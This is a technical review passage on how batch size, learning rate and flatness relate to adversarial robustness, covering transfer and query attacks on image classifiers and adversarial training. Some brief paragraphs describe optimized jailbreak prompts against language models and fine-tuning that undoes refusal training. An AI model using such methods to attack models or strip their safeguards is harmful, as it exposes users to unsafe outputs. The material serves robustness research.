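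Longer training produces larger margins without anyone rescaling the weights. Once a network classifies every training image correctly, it can still lower the cross-entropy loss by becoming more confident. This suggests how small batches could end at low λ_θ even if noise had no effect. Kamath and colleagues used a fixed learning rate, which summed over all training steps to 625 at B = 64 and 19.5 at B = 2,048. Suppose the one-pixel classifier starts at θ = 0 and trains on x = 1 in small gradient steps.

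| Summed learning rate | Final θ | Weight curvature | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | 2.87 | 0.051 | 1 |
| 625 | 6.43 | 0.0016 | 1 |

The longer run ends with 1/32 of the curvature and exactly the same robustness. If η/B is held constant, the summed learning rate is the same at every batch size, so this account also predicts that λ_θ does not vary with batch size, as Kamath and colleagues observed.

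This is an inference from a toy model, and it explains only the curvature. Robust accuracy in the real networks also changed with batch size, which a difference in confidence alone cannot explain. Longer training could also have moved the decision boundaries, in which case it would have caused both the low λ_θ and the high robust accuracy. One could test the confidence explanation by multiplying each network's scores by a constant so that all the networks have the same training loss, then measuring λ_θ again. This would leave robust accuracy unchanged, and any remaining difference in λ_θ would have to come from something other than overall confidence.

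### Flat regions on the wrong side of the boundary

Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, rescaled real networks in this way. They measured "relative sharpness", the trace of the Hessian for the last layer's weights w multiplied by the squared size of those weights. For a single image it equals

‖w‖² · ‖φ‖² · Σ_k p_k(1 − p_k),

where φ is the vector of features entering the last layer and p_k is the probability of class k. They multiplied w by factors from 0.25 to 50 in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and followed the loss along the path of a weak 25-step L2 attack with ε = 0.025.

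At large factors, the loss stayed almost constant for much of the path and then rose sharply at a point that differed from image to image. Images with lower sharpness at the start had wider flat stretches around them, but these were still too narrow to prevent misclassification.

Walter and colleagues also prove that low sharpness guarantees some robustness, up to a ceiling. Suppose the features change by at most L times as much as the image does and φ has a length of at least r. If one tolerates a loss increase of τ, the guaranteed L2 distance cannot exceed

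(r/L²) · (24τ/(km))^{1/3}

for k classes and m features, however flat the loss. With r = 1, k = 10, m = 512 and τ = 0.1, this is 0.078 for L = 1 and 0.00078 for L = 10. (The proof assumes images scaled to a length of at most 1.) The true safe distance may be greater, but flattening the last layer cannot raise the guarantee any further.

In *The Uncanny Valley*, Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2024) tracked relative sharpness during a stronger attack, 10 steps of PGD at ε = 8/255, on four kinds of network. On CIFAR-10, sharpness rose for about three steps and then fell almost to zero, while the loss kept climbing. The attack had crossed the decision boundary and reached a flat region where the network was confidently wrong. Sharpness can be low there because its formula does not include the correct label. For example, the sum of p_k(1 − p_k) is the same whether the correct class has probability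 0.0001 and another class has 0.9999, or the reverse.

Adversarial training moved these valleys farther from the original images. For networks trained at ε above 5/255, a 20-step attack at ε = 12/255 stayed in sharp regions, but a 50-step attack at ε = 24/255 reached flat ones. The pattern was weaker in three language models attacked with optimized jailbreak prompts, and for Llama 2 the average sharpness stayed fairly high throughout.

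However, the valley may not be flat for the network as a whole. Relative sharpness covers only the last layer, and the accompanying proof treats each earlier layer separately. Changing two layers together can alter the loss sharply. One example is a network with score θ₂ · max(0, θ₁x), evaluated at x = 1, where we can compare a confidently correct score with a confidently wrong one.

| | Score +10 | Score −10 |
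|---|---|---|
| θ₁, θ₂ | 3.16, 3.16 | 3.16, −3.16 |
| Second derivative along either weight alone | 0.00045 | 0.00045 |
| Weight curvature λ_θ | 0.0009 | 1.0 |

Measured one weight at a time, the loss is equally flat in both cases, but λ_θ is about a thousand times higher for the wrong answer. The 2024 result therefore shows that flatness in one layer does not indicate a correct answer, but it does not settle whether full weight curvature would be equally misleading.

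Greater confidence probably doesn't fully explain why the small-batch networks in the 2018 result were flatter. C1 misclassified over a fifth of its test images at every batch size, and greater confidence would not flatten the loss on those images as it does on correctly classified ones. Yet λ_θ on the test loss was 115 times lower at B = 16 than at B = 2,048.

### Sharpness-aware minimization in natural training

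If flatness in the weights protects against attack, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) should raise robust accuracy even when a network never trains on adversarial examples. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Wei, Zhu and Zhang (2023) reported that it does. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) gave a fuller account in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*. They trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs and averaged the results of three runs.

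| Training | Clean accuracy | FGSM, ε = 1/255 | 10-step PGD, ε = 1/255 | AutoAttack, L2, ε = 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 94.5% | 63.4% | 37.9% | 31.7% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.1 | 95.4% | 63.3% | 46.2% | 43.6% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 94.7% | 69.6% | 56.4% | 51.8% |
| Adversarial training, L-infinity, ε = 8/255 | 84.5% | 81.9% | 81.8% | 79.5% |

SAM raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack by up to 20 points with no loss of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy rose from 11.4% with SGD to 25.4% with SAM. Zhang and colleagues highlight a larger jump, from 3.4%, but that compares SAM with Adam, which did much worse than SGD. At ρ = 0.1, SAM had no benefit under FGSM but gained eight points under PGD, so a study that relied on FGSM would have missed the improvement.

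These attacks are very weak. An L-infinity limit of 1/255 lets each pixel change by one level, while the usual CIFAR-10 test allows eight. At eight levels, the naturally trained ResNet-18 of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had no robust accuracy. The gain also depends on the network. Under AutoAttack, SAM added 11.9 points on the 18-layer network at ρ = 0.1, but only 2.4 on a wider residual network and 2.9 on a vision transformer. The gain did not extend to ordinary image damage such as fog and snow, where SAM's accuracy at ρ = 0.3 was 32.6%, against 34.9% for SGD.

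Zhang and colleagues explain the benefit much as Ma and Ying do, by noting that changes to a layer's weights and changes to its input both shift the layer's output. They also analyse a linear classifier that can use one reliable feature and many weak ones, where small attacks can reverse only the weak features. Guarding against weight changes of size 0.1 raises the classifier's relative reliance on the reliable feature by about 0.7%. Adversarial training doubles that reliance if the attack size ε is half the average strength of a weak feature. This fits the wide gap between SAM and adversarial training in the experiments.

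The results with SAM are the most direct evidence that seeking flatness can improve robustness, because the batch size did not have to change. But SAM alters the whole course of training, and may make a network more robust by some means other than lowering λ_θ. Rescaling the last layer lowers curvature without improving robustness, so flatness helps only when training achieves it by changing what the network computes.

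## A 2025 test of batch size against two kinds of attacker

The 2018 comparison of batch sizes and the later retest by Kamath and colleagues relied on FGSM and PGD, which need the gradients of the network under attack. Computing those gradients requires a copy of the network, which someone attacking an online image classifier usually doesn't have. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (Zimmer and Karame, 2025) measured how batch size, learning rate, momentum and weight decay affect two attacks that work without a copy. The settings that protected a network against one attack often weakened it against the other. Earlier, Burkard and Lagesse (2019) concluded in *Can Intelligent Hyperparameter Selection Improve Resistance to Adversarial Examples?* that training settings affect resistance but cannot rule out adversarial examples on their own.

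### Attacking without a copy of the network

In a transfer attack, the attacker trains substitute networks, called surrogates, computes adversarial examples against them, and sends those images to the target. This often works because separately trained networks tend to make similar mistakes. Zimmer and Karame used the Common Weakness attack, which searches for images that fool several surrogates at once. It also uses an idea from sharpness-aware minimization and searches for images around which the surrogates' loss is both high and flat, since these are more likely to fool a network whose loss differs slightly from the surrogates'.

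In a query attack, the attacker sends altered images to the target model and uses the outputs to improve the images. Square Attack changes a randomly placed square of pixels, keeps the change if the model's class scores move towards a mistake, and repeats. Zimmer and Karame allowed it 500 queries per image. The AutoAttack bundle also includes Square Attack but normally allows 5,000.

### The networks and the settings

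In most experiments, Zimmer and Karame trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for up to 200 epochs, using 40,000 of the training images to train the model and the other 10,000 for validation. The default settings were a learning rate of 0.1, a batch size of 128, momentum of 0.9 and weight decay of 0.0005. They varied one setting at a time, so every batch size from 32 to 2,048 started with the default learning rate. They attacked 1,000 test images at ε = 8/255 and averaged each result over three training runs.

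They also tested ensembles of three, five or seven networks, which classify an image by averaging the networks' scores. In some ensembles, every network trained on the full data set from a different random start. In others, each network trained on its own share of the images, as might happen if several organisations could not pool their data.

### Results for batch size

The table compares a single network with an ensemble of three networks that each trained on a random third of the images.

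| B | Single: clean | Single: transfer | Single: query | Split data: clean | Split data: transfer | Split data: query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 94% | 0% | 36% | 93% | 1% | 48% |
| 64 | 95% | 0% | 36% | 93% | 1% | 48% |
| 128 | 95% | 0% | 34% | 92% | 5% | 48% |
| 256 | 95% | 0% | 32% | 91% | 44% | 45% |
| 512 | 94% | 2% | 33% | 89% | 51% | 41% |
| 1,024 | 93% | 12% | 36% | 85% | 62% | 36% |
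| 2,048 | 91% | 27% | 28% | 79% | 66% | 34% |

For networks trained on all the data, robust accuracy under the query attack hardly depended on batch size. An ensemble of seven scored 48% at B = 32 and 47% at B = 2,048. The single network dropped to 28% at the largest batch, but this may be partly chance, because with its default setting it scored 26%, 28%, 29% and 34% across the four sets of experiments, even though each figure averages three runs.

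Larger batches clearly helped against the transfer attack. Zimmer and Karame say the improvement for full-data networks begins only at B = 2,048, where robust accuracy averaged 26% across the single network and the ensembles. But in their results it begins earlier, with robust accuracy of 11% to 13% at B = 1,024.

This is the opposite of what the 2018 study would lead one to expect. At B = 32, an attacker who could choose between the two methods would fool the single network on every image by using transfer. At B = 2,048, either method would leave about 27% of the images correctly classified. However, an attacker with a copy of the network would lower this accuracy further. At the same ε, PGD reduced the accuracy of the naturally trained ResNet-18 of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues to 0%. Even without a copy, an attacker who made ten times as many queries would probably lower the query results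 considerably.

The ensembles trained on split data changed much more. Their average robust accuracy under transfer attacks reached 64% at B = 2,048, but they became less robust to query attacks. In the table, the ensemble's robust accuracy under the query attack falls from 48% at B = 32 to 34% at B = 2,048. About half of that drop could come from lower clean accuracy. Of the images the ensemble classifies correctly before the attack, the share it still classifies correctly afterward falls from 52% to 43%. If that share had stayed at 52%, robust accuracy would have fallen only to 41%.

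These networks may also have trained too little. With a third of the 40,000 images each, they get fewer than seven updates per epoch at B = 2,048, or about 1,300 in 200 epochs. A network trained on all the images gets about 3,900 at the same batch size. A batch size of 2,048 is therefore more extreme when the data is split.

### Results for learning rate

Learning rate had a larger effect on the single network. These runs all used B = 128.

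| Learning rate | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, transfer | Robust accuracy, query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |
| 0.0004 | 85% | 41% | 17% |
| 0.001 | 89% | 31% | 20% |
| 0.002 | 91% | 15% | 20% |
| 0.004 | 92% | 5% | 21% |
| 0.01 | 93% | 1% | 22% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 0% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 93% | 0% | 26% |

Lowering the rate from 0.1 to 0.0001 raised transfer robustness from 0% to 48% and halved query robustness. The same trade-off appeared on ImageNet, with a smaller gain in transfer robustness. Lowering the rate from 0.1 to 0.001 there raised transfer robustness from 11% to 20%, but reduced query robustness from 34% to 12% and clean accuracy from 69% to 47%.

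Poor training in general does not explain the resistance to transfer. Raising momentum to 0.99 cut the single network's clean accuracy to 84%, about the same as at the lowest learning rates, but its transfer robustness was only 4%.

### Why the attacks favour opposite settings

A query attack searches for a weakness in the target, so it works better when the target's scores change quickly as the image changes. A transfer attack changes the image in a direction that fools the surrogates, and it succeeds only if that direction also fools the target. A target whose scores change quickly can therefore help a query attacker but still resist transferred images, because the directions that change its scores most differ from those of the surrogates.

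This holds exactly for linear classifiers. Suppose an attacker has to lower the target's score by 1 to cause a mistake. Moving the image a distance r down the target's gradient lowers the score by r times the gradient's length. Moving it the same distance down the surrogate's gradient multiplies that drop by the cosine similarity of the two gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

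| | Gentle target, similar to the surrogate | Steep target, unlike the surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the target's gradient | 1 | 4 |
| Cosine similarity with the surrogate | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Distance needed along the target's gradient | 1 | 0.25 |
| Distance needed along the surrogate's gradient | 1.25 | 2.5 |

The steep target is four times easier to fool directly and twice as hard to fool by transfer.

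Zimmer and Karame measured this similarity between a surrogate trained at a learning rate of 0.1 and targets trained at various rates. The median similarity was about 0.25 for targets trained at high rates and approached 0 for targets trained at low rates.

All ten surrogates in the attack were trained with default settings, so they differed from a target trained at a very low learning rate. An attacker who guessed that the target used a low rate might get around the defence by training surrogates the same way. Zimmer and Karame report no such test, so part of the 48% may reflect the mismatch in settings. Part of the gain at B = 2,048 may have the same cause, since the surrogates used batches of 128.

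Their theory attributes transfer robustness to both low similarity and high input curvature, λ_x. It uses an upper bound on the probability that an adversarial example transfers. The target contributes the term

ξ / (ℓ − εb(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − λ_x ε²),

and the surrogate contributes a similar one. Here ξ is the target's average loss, ℓ is the smallest loss it would have on any image given a wrong label, b is a limit on the length of its input gradient, and S is the highest cosine similarity between the two networks' gradients. Zimmer and Karame state that the bound falls as the target's λ_x rises. The formula implies the opposite, because a larger λ_x makes the denominator smaller. With ξ = 0.01, ℓ = 5 and ε = b = 1, the results are:

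| S | λ_x | Target's term |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.0045 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.0083 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.0077 |

Lower similarity reduces the bound, but here not enough to offset the higher curvature. The experiments still show that low learning rates protect against this transfer attack. The bound supports only the part of the explanation that concerns similarity.

### Batch size or the ratio of learning rate to batch size

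Because the learning rate stayed at 0.1, η/B fell 64-fold between B = 32 and B = 2,048. The batch-size experiment therefore has the same confound as the 2018 experiment. The learning-rate experiment allows a rough check, since η = 0.1 with B = 2,048 has the same ratio as η = 0.00625 with B = 128. The nearest rates tested at B = 128 were 0.004 and 0.008.

| η | B | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, transfer | Robust accuracy, query |
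|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 128 | 92% | 5% | 21% |
| 0.008 | 128 | 93% | 1% | 23% |
| 0.1 | 2,048 | 91% | 27% | 28% |

If η/B determined transfer robustness, the last row would be between 1% and 5%. The amount of training is also the same at equal η/B, so it does not explain the difference unless early stopping changed the number of epochs. Batch normalization may be a cause if the large-batch network normalized over all 2,048 images at once, because its surrogates trained with much smaller groups.

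Query robustness is more consistent with control by η/B. The default network scored 34% in the batch-size experiment and 26% in the learning-rate experiment, so it is fairest to compare each result with the default from the same experiment. Moving to the lower ratio lowered the score by 6 points when the batch grew and by 3 to 5 points when the learning rate fell.

The ratio may also explain why batch size had so little effect on query robustness, when Yao and colleagues had found a steep decline under FGSM. With momentum included, the ratio started at about 0.0005 even at B = 2,048. That is three times the ratio that Kamath and colleagues held constant when they found similar robust accuracy across batch sizes. Using more momentum to raise the ratio further brought them no consistent benefit. At η = 0.0001 and B = 128, the ratio is about a twentieth of theirs, and query robustness is half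 its default value. The networks and attacks differ, so the numbers need not match exactly, but both studies are consistent with a higher ratio helping up to a point and then making little difference.

### The assumed link between the two curvatures

Zimmer and Karame explain the effect of training settings through curvature. Work on the edge of stability shows that a lower learning rate allows higher weight curvature λ_θ, and they assume that input curvature λ_x rises with it. The distance bound of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues implies that higher λ_x should bring the nearest adversarial example closer. Zimmer and Karame checked their assumption on 100 CIFAR-10 images and found that λ_x increased as the learning rate fell. They did not repeat the check for batch size.

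The 2018 measurements by Yao and colleagues conflict with this assumption. When the batch size for their C2 network rose from 256 to 2,048, λ_θ rose about sevenfold, but λ_x fell from 12.10 to 0.145 on training images and from 704 to 260 on test images.

Differences in confidence may explain some of the disagreement, because confidence flattens the cross-entropy loss. A network trained at η = 0.0001 reaches only 83% clean accuracy and is probably less certain on many images, which would raise its λ_x even if its decision boundaries were no closer to them. But all the C2 networks classified every training image correctly. Measuring the distance to the decision boundary directly would avoid this problem.

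### Searching all four settings together

Zimmer and Karame then used a genetic algorithm to look for settings that resist both attacks. The algorithm tried 100 combinations, repeatedly altering and recombining the better ones. For the single network, the chosen combination had a batch size of 1,024, a learning rate of 0.13 and very little weight decay. This combination reached 51% robust accuracy under transfer attacks and 30% under query attacks, with 87% clean accuracy.

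The best batch size depended on the kind of model. It was also 1,024 for the ensemble trained on the full data set, but 32 for both ensembles trained on split data. These results are somewhat inflated because they come from the best of many trials. The single network's 30% under query attacks is within the range of results for the default setting. Adversarial training did much better, with about 69% under transfer attacks and 68% under query attacks, at almost the same clean accuracy.

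### When a higher learning rate stops helping

Query robustness levelled off at high learning rates. Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025) offer one reason the benefit might end in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*. They studied networks in which a few units hold most of the weight. Engineers like such networks because they can be compressed by deleting the other units, with little loss of accuracy.

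The concentration also gives an attacker a few very sensitive units to target. Under an L-infinity limit of ε, an attacker can shift a first-layer unit's weighted sum by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of its weights. Suppose a layer has four units with four weights each. If all 16 weights equal 1, the attacker can shift each unit by at most 4ε. If one unit has four weights of 2 and all other weights are 0, the sum of the squared weights is still 16, but the attacker can shift that unit by up to 8ε.

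In most of their experiments, Barsbey and colleagues deliberately made networks compressible by adding a penalty to the loss or restricting the form of the weights. This lowered robust accuracy in fully connected, convolutional and transformer networks, and adversarial training did not remove the effect. In one other experiment, they changed only the initial learning rate. Raising it improved robustness to L-infinity attacks at first, but the gain quickly disappeared once the weights began to concentrate in fewer units.

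This may be why higher learning rates stopped helping in the query experiments, although Zimmer and Karame did not measure compressibility. It is also another reason λ_θ can be misleading, since a higher learning rate can keep lowering the limit on weight curvature after robustness has stopped improving.

### Learning rate and batch size in fine-tuned language models

For language models, the closest evidence comes from fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on a smaller data set. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on seven tasks at learning rates of 0.00002 and 0.0002. The higher rate generally improved accuracy, but on most tasks it made the models comply with harmful requests more often. This can be consistent with the image results, where a higher rate helped against attackers who query the model, because the language models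 had already learned to refuse harmful requests and larger updates can undo that training.

Batch size has received less attention. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) reports that harmful behaviour tended to peak at batch sizes between 10 and 20 when a model was fine-tuned on 100 selected examples. A batch size of 20 allows only five updates per epoch, so this result also doesn't separate the effect of batch size from that of the number of updates.

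Transfer attacks also exist for language models, where an attacker can build prompts against a public model and use them on versions that others have fine-tuned from it. *One Leak Away* (2025) varied the fine-tuning learning rate at a fixed batch size and found that such an attack worked about equally well at every rate tested. The target starts as a copy of the attacker's surrogate, so the two may stay too similar for a change in learning rate to offer the protection seen in image classifiers trained from scratch.

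## Batch size when the training itself is adversarial

In Zimmer and Karame's experiments, adversarial training protected networks much better than any choice of batch size or learning rate. It still requires choosing a batch size, and the results for natural training may not apply to adversarial training because the loss is different.

### How batch size enters the objective

Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss within ε of each image. For each batch, an attack such as PGD finds a perturbation δᵢ for every image, and the update then treats these perturbations as fixed:

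θ_new = θ − η · (1/B) · Σ ∇_θ L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ).

As in natural training, a larger B reduces the sampling error and the number of updates per epoch. With batch normalization, if the network normalizes over the current batch during the attack, the perturbation of one image also depends on the other images. Using averages stored from earlier batches removes this dependence. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) compared the two methods on six networks at a batch size of 128. Stored averages raised clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points but changed robust accuracy under AutoAttack by at most 0.34 points.

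### Four batch sizes on two networks

Pang and colleagues listed the settings of 21 earlier methods for CIFAR-10. The batch sizes ranged from 32 to 256, and 11 of the methods used 128. They then tested four batch sizes on a ResNet-18 and a larger wide residual network, training each for 110 epochs at ε = 8/255. They ran every batch size with a learning rate of 0.1 and again with the rate scaled linearly with batch size (0.1 at B = 128). They measured robust accuracy against 10-step PGD with five restarts, at the epoch where it was highest.

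| Network | B | Clean, η = 0.1 | Robust, η = 0.1 | Clean, scaled η | Robust, scaled η |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 64 | 80.08% | 51.31% | 82.44% | 52.48% |
| ResNet-18 | 128 | 82.52% | 53.58% | 82.52% | 53.58% |
| ResNet-18 | 256 | 83.33% | 52.20% | 82.24% | 52.52% |
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 83.40% | 50.69% | 82.16% | 53.36% |
| Wide | 64 | 84.20% | 54.69% | 85.40% | 54.86% |
| Wide | 128 | 86.07% | 56.60% | 86.07% | 56.60% |
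| Wide | 256 | 86.21% | 52.90% | 85.89% | 56.09% |
| Wide | 512 | 86.29% | 50.17% | 86.47% | 55.49% |

At the fixed learning rate, raising B from 128 to 512 lowered robust accuracy by 2.9 points on the ResNet-18 and 6.4 on the wide network, while clean accuracy rose slightly. Scaling the rate recovered most of the drop, leaving gaps of 0.2 and 1.1 points. Kamath and colleagues found the same pattern in natural training. But more noise did not always help. At B = 64, the fixed rate gives twice the η/B of the default setting, and both networks did worse there than at the scaled rate.

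Weight decay may explain part of the drop at the fixed learning rate, since larger batches mean fewer updates and so less shrinkage of the weights. Going from B = 128 to 512 is like cutting the weight decay from 0.0005 to 0.000125. Pang and colleagues found that weaker weight decay made robust accuracy decline more in late training, and that a slightly different value could lower it by more than seven points. Scaling the learning rate linearly with batch size restores both the shrinkage and the noise, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

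The remaining differences at the scaled rate are hard to interpret. They favour B = 128, but the team took its other settings from that batch size, and the table appears to give only one run per setting.

These effects are all small compared with the benefit of adversarial training itself. At the same ε, the naturally trained ResNet-18 of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had no robust accuracy under PGD, so adversarial training adds roughly 50 points. Changing the batch size made a difference of at most 6.4 points at a fixed learning rate and 1.7 at a scaled one. Replacing SGD with Adam lowered the ResNet-18's robust accuracy by 4.7 points.

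### Larger batches and more data

In the same year, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) found in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* that a larger batch was slightly better. They also scaled the learning rate, and B = 512 beat B = 128 by 0.88 points of robust accuracy at ε = 8/255. Ten runs of their baseline at B = 128 averaged 50.80% with a spread of 0.23 points, so the gain is probably real. When they added 500,000 unlabelled images to the training data, the best batch size was 1,024. The extra images raised the baseline to 58.41%, a far larger gain than either increase in batch size gave.

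Later work used even larger batches as the data grew. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) trained on CIFAR-10 and images generated by a diffusion model. The table gives their results for one wide residual network under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. An epoch here means 50,000 images, real or generated.

| Generated images | B | Epochs | Updates | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
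|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 512 | 400 | 39,000 | 91.12% | 63.35% |
| 1 million | 1,024 | 800 | 39,000 | 91.43% | 63.96% |
| 50 million | 2,048 | 1,600 | 39,000 | 92.27% | 67.17% |
| 20 million | 2,048 | 2,400 | 59,000 | 92.44% | 67.31% |

The first two rows come close to an experiment that was missing for natural training. Both runs made the same number of updates and started from a learning rate of 0.2, so the summed learning rate was the same while η/B was halved. Robust accuracy was 0.6 points higher with the larger batch, about five times the 0.12-point spread that Wang and colleagues measured over five runs at B = 512. Less noise did not reduce robust accuracy here, but the larger-batch run also processed twice as many images, which could have hidden a small loss.

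Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, chose the batch size and learning rate by search.

| Training images | B | Learning rate | η/B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 million | 1,024 | 0.3 | 0.00029 |
| More than 10 million, up to 200 million | 2,048 | 0.2 | 0.00010 |
| 300 million | 2,048 | 0.1 | 0.00005 |

The best η/B fell by a factor of six as the data grew. The study's most robust network trained on 300 million generated images and reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255, three points above the previous record. Its η/B was a sixteenth of the default in Pang and colleagues' experiments. A network trained with a large batch and a low noise level can therefore be very robust, at least when it rarely sees the same image twice.

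### Robust overfitting

The amount of data matters so much because adversarial training is prone to robust overfitting, which Rice, Wong and Kolter described in 2020. Robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through training and then declines, while robust accuracy on training images keeps improving. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that the decline is worse at larger ε and fairly mild at ε = 2/255.

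Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, give a typical case. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs at ε = 8/255, with B = 128, and cut the learning rate tenfold at epochs 60, 90 and 120. Soon after the first cut, the adversarial loss on test images began to rise. Under AutoAttack, the final network correctly classified 89.3% of training images but only 37.2% of test images. Stopping at the epoch with the best robust accuracy on held-out images raised the test figure to 45.4%.

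Batch size seems to affect mainly this late decline. Stutz and colleagues found that a smaller batch improved the final network's robust accuracy. Xu and Zhang compared batches of 64, 128 and 256, apparently at the same learning rate, and saw a stronger late decline with larger batches. Training with a batch of 256 involves a quarter as many updates as training with a batch of 64, which should delay overfitting, so too little training is an unlikely cause. Lower noise is a better explanation, though weaker shrinkage from weight decay could again contribute.

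This also helps reconcile the other results. Pang et al. and Gowal et al. reported the best epoch of each run, which avoids much of the decline. Wang et al. found that generated images eliminated robust overfitting, and their large batches did well.

### Flatness of the adversarial loss

Stutz and colleagues asked whether robust overfitting goes with a loss of flatness. Their main measure is the average rise in the adversarial loss when the weights change at random:

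average over ν of L_adv(θ + ν) − L_adv(θ),

where L_adv is the loss after an attack and ν is a random change of up to half the length of each layer's weights. They ran a new attack for every changed set of weights. Because the size of ν depends on the size of the weights, rescaling a layer does not affect the measure. It does affect weight curvature, λ_θ. Scaling their network's weights up or down moved λ_θ from 1,990 to 505 or 7,936 without changing its robustness.

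Flatness worsened as robust overfitting set in. Across all the networks they trained, using many variants of adversarial training, the measure had a correlation of 0.85 with the adversarial loss on test images. A version that used the most damaging weight change instead of random ones had a correlation of only 0.54, and they found no correlation between λ_θ and robustness.

The clean loss can be perfectly flat in a direction in weight space where the adversarial loss is not. For example, a linear classifier with weights (5, 0) has a clean margin of 5 on the image x = (1, 0). An L-infinity attack with ε = 0.2 lowers the margin by 0.2 times the sum of the absolute weights, to 4. Raising the second weight from 0 to 15 leaves the clean loss at 0.007, because the second pixel is zero. But the attacker can change that pixel, so the margin under attack falls to 1 and the adversarial loss rises from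 0.018 to 0.313. Stutz and colleagues accordingly say that flatness of the clean loss, which Yao and colleagues had measured, cannot be expected to track robustness.

Adversarial weight perturbation, which Wu, Xia and Wang proposed in 2020, makes flatness part of the objective. It applies the idea of sharpness-aware minimization to the adversarial loss:

min over θ of max over ν of the average of [ max over δ of L(θ + ν, x + δ, y) ].

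Each update thus trains the network to withstand a harmful change to its weights as well as to the images. The table compares this method with others from the experiments of Stutz and colleagues. Entropy-SGD is also designed to find flat regions of the loss, label smoothing discourages very confident predictions, and SiLU is a smooth replacement for the ReLU. The first column describes the final network, and a low value there means a flat loss.

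| Method | Average rise in loss | Robust, training images | Robust, test images | Robust, test images, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 1.21 | 89.3% | 37.2% | 45.4% |
| + weight perturbation | 0.35 | 56.9% | 45.7% | 46.4% |
| + Entropy-SGD | 0.28 | 53.9% | 41.4% | 43.1% |
| + label smoothing | 0.65 | 92.0% | 38.8% | 46.0% |
| + SiLU | 1.71 | 94.4% | 40.0% | 46.3% |
| + unlabelled images | 0.32 | 56.8% | 51.1% | 51.1% |

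Weight perturbation raised the final robust accuracy by 8.5 points. Most of that gain came from avoiding the decline late in training, since the gain was one point with early stopping. Entropy-SGD produced the flattest network but the lowest robust accuracy with early stopping. Flatness at the end of training therefore seems to be a better indicator of how badly a network has overfitted than of how robust it could have been.

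The network's confidence may also inflate the correlation of 0.85. When a network is confidently wrong about an attacked image, the loss is roughly the gap between the wrong class's score and the right class's score. Doubling all the scores then doubles both the loss and its response to a change in the weights, without changing the predicted class of any image. Label smoothing fits this account, as it nearly halved the measure but raised final robust accuracy by only 1.6 points.

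### Where theory favours larger or smaller batches

Adversarial training has a source of noise that natural training can escape. In least squares with an L2 attack, let r = θ·x − y be the error on the unaltered input. The worst loss within ε is (|r| + ε‖θ‖)², and its gradient is

2r(1 + ε‖θ‖/|r|) · x + 2ε(|r|/‖θ‖ + ε) · θ.

The first part is the ordinary gradient, 2rx, times a factor that grows as the error shrinks. With ‖θ‖ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the factor is 2 at r = 0.1 and 11 at r = 0.01. The second part pulls the weights towards zero, like weight decay. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, proves a version of this equivalence for SGD with one new example per update. He also shows that no constant learning rate guarantees steady progress towards the best weights, even on noiseless data. On such data, every example's gradient is zero at the solution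 of ordinary least squares but generally not at the solution of the adversarial version, so sampling noise keeps moving the weights. Sabelli doesn't compare batch sizes, but averaging over more examples should reduce this movement, which is a reason to expect larger batches to help late in training.

Xu and Zhang's theory allows for effects in both directions. They derive an upper limit on the average adversarial loss on new data, treating the final weights as a random draw from the region that SGD wanders through. Let σ² be the variance of the weights along a Hessian eigenvector with curvature λ. Two of the terms are

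½λσ² and −(1/(2β)) · ln σ²,

where β is about 224 for CIFAR-10. The first is the extra loss from wandering, and the second is a penalty for confining the weights too tightly. Well below the stability limit, λσ² is about ηv/(2(1 − m)), where m is the momentum and v is the variance of the minibatch gradient. A larger batch reduces v, so it lowers the first term and raises the second. For a given curvature, their sum is smallest when λσ² = 1/β, or about 0.0045. Above that noise level a larger batch should help, and below it a larger batch should hurt.

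The theory explains results afterwards better than it predicts them. Xu and Zhang attribute robust overfitting at B = 128 mainly to growth in the first term. Between epochs 100 and 150, after the learning rate fell from 0.1 to 0.01, the top eigenvalues grew about fourfold and the noise variance doubled. A larger batch shrinks the first term, but the late decline still got worse, which they attribute to the second term. They estimate both terms from only the 20 largest eigenvalues and do not treat the results as calibrated bounds. The noise also differed by orders of magnitude between batch sizes. Averaging alone would produce only a fourfold difference between 64 and 256, so the networks must have differed in other ways too.

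In their analysis, weight perturbation also had mixed results. It kept both curvature and noise low late in training but left the training loss high, which suggests that it penalises some directions the network needs to fit attacked images.

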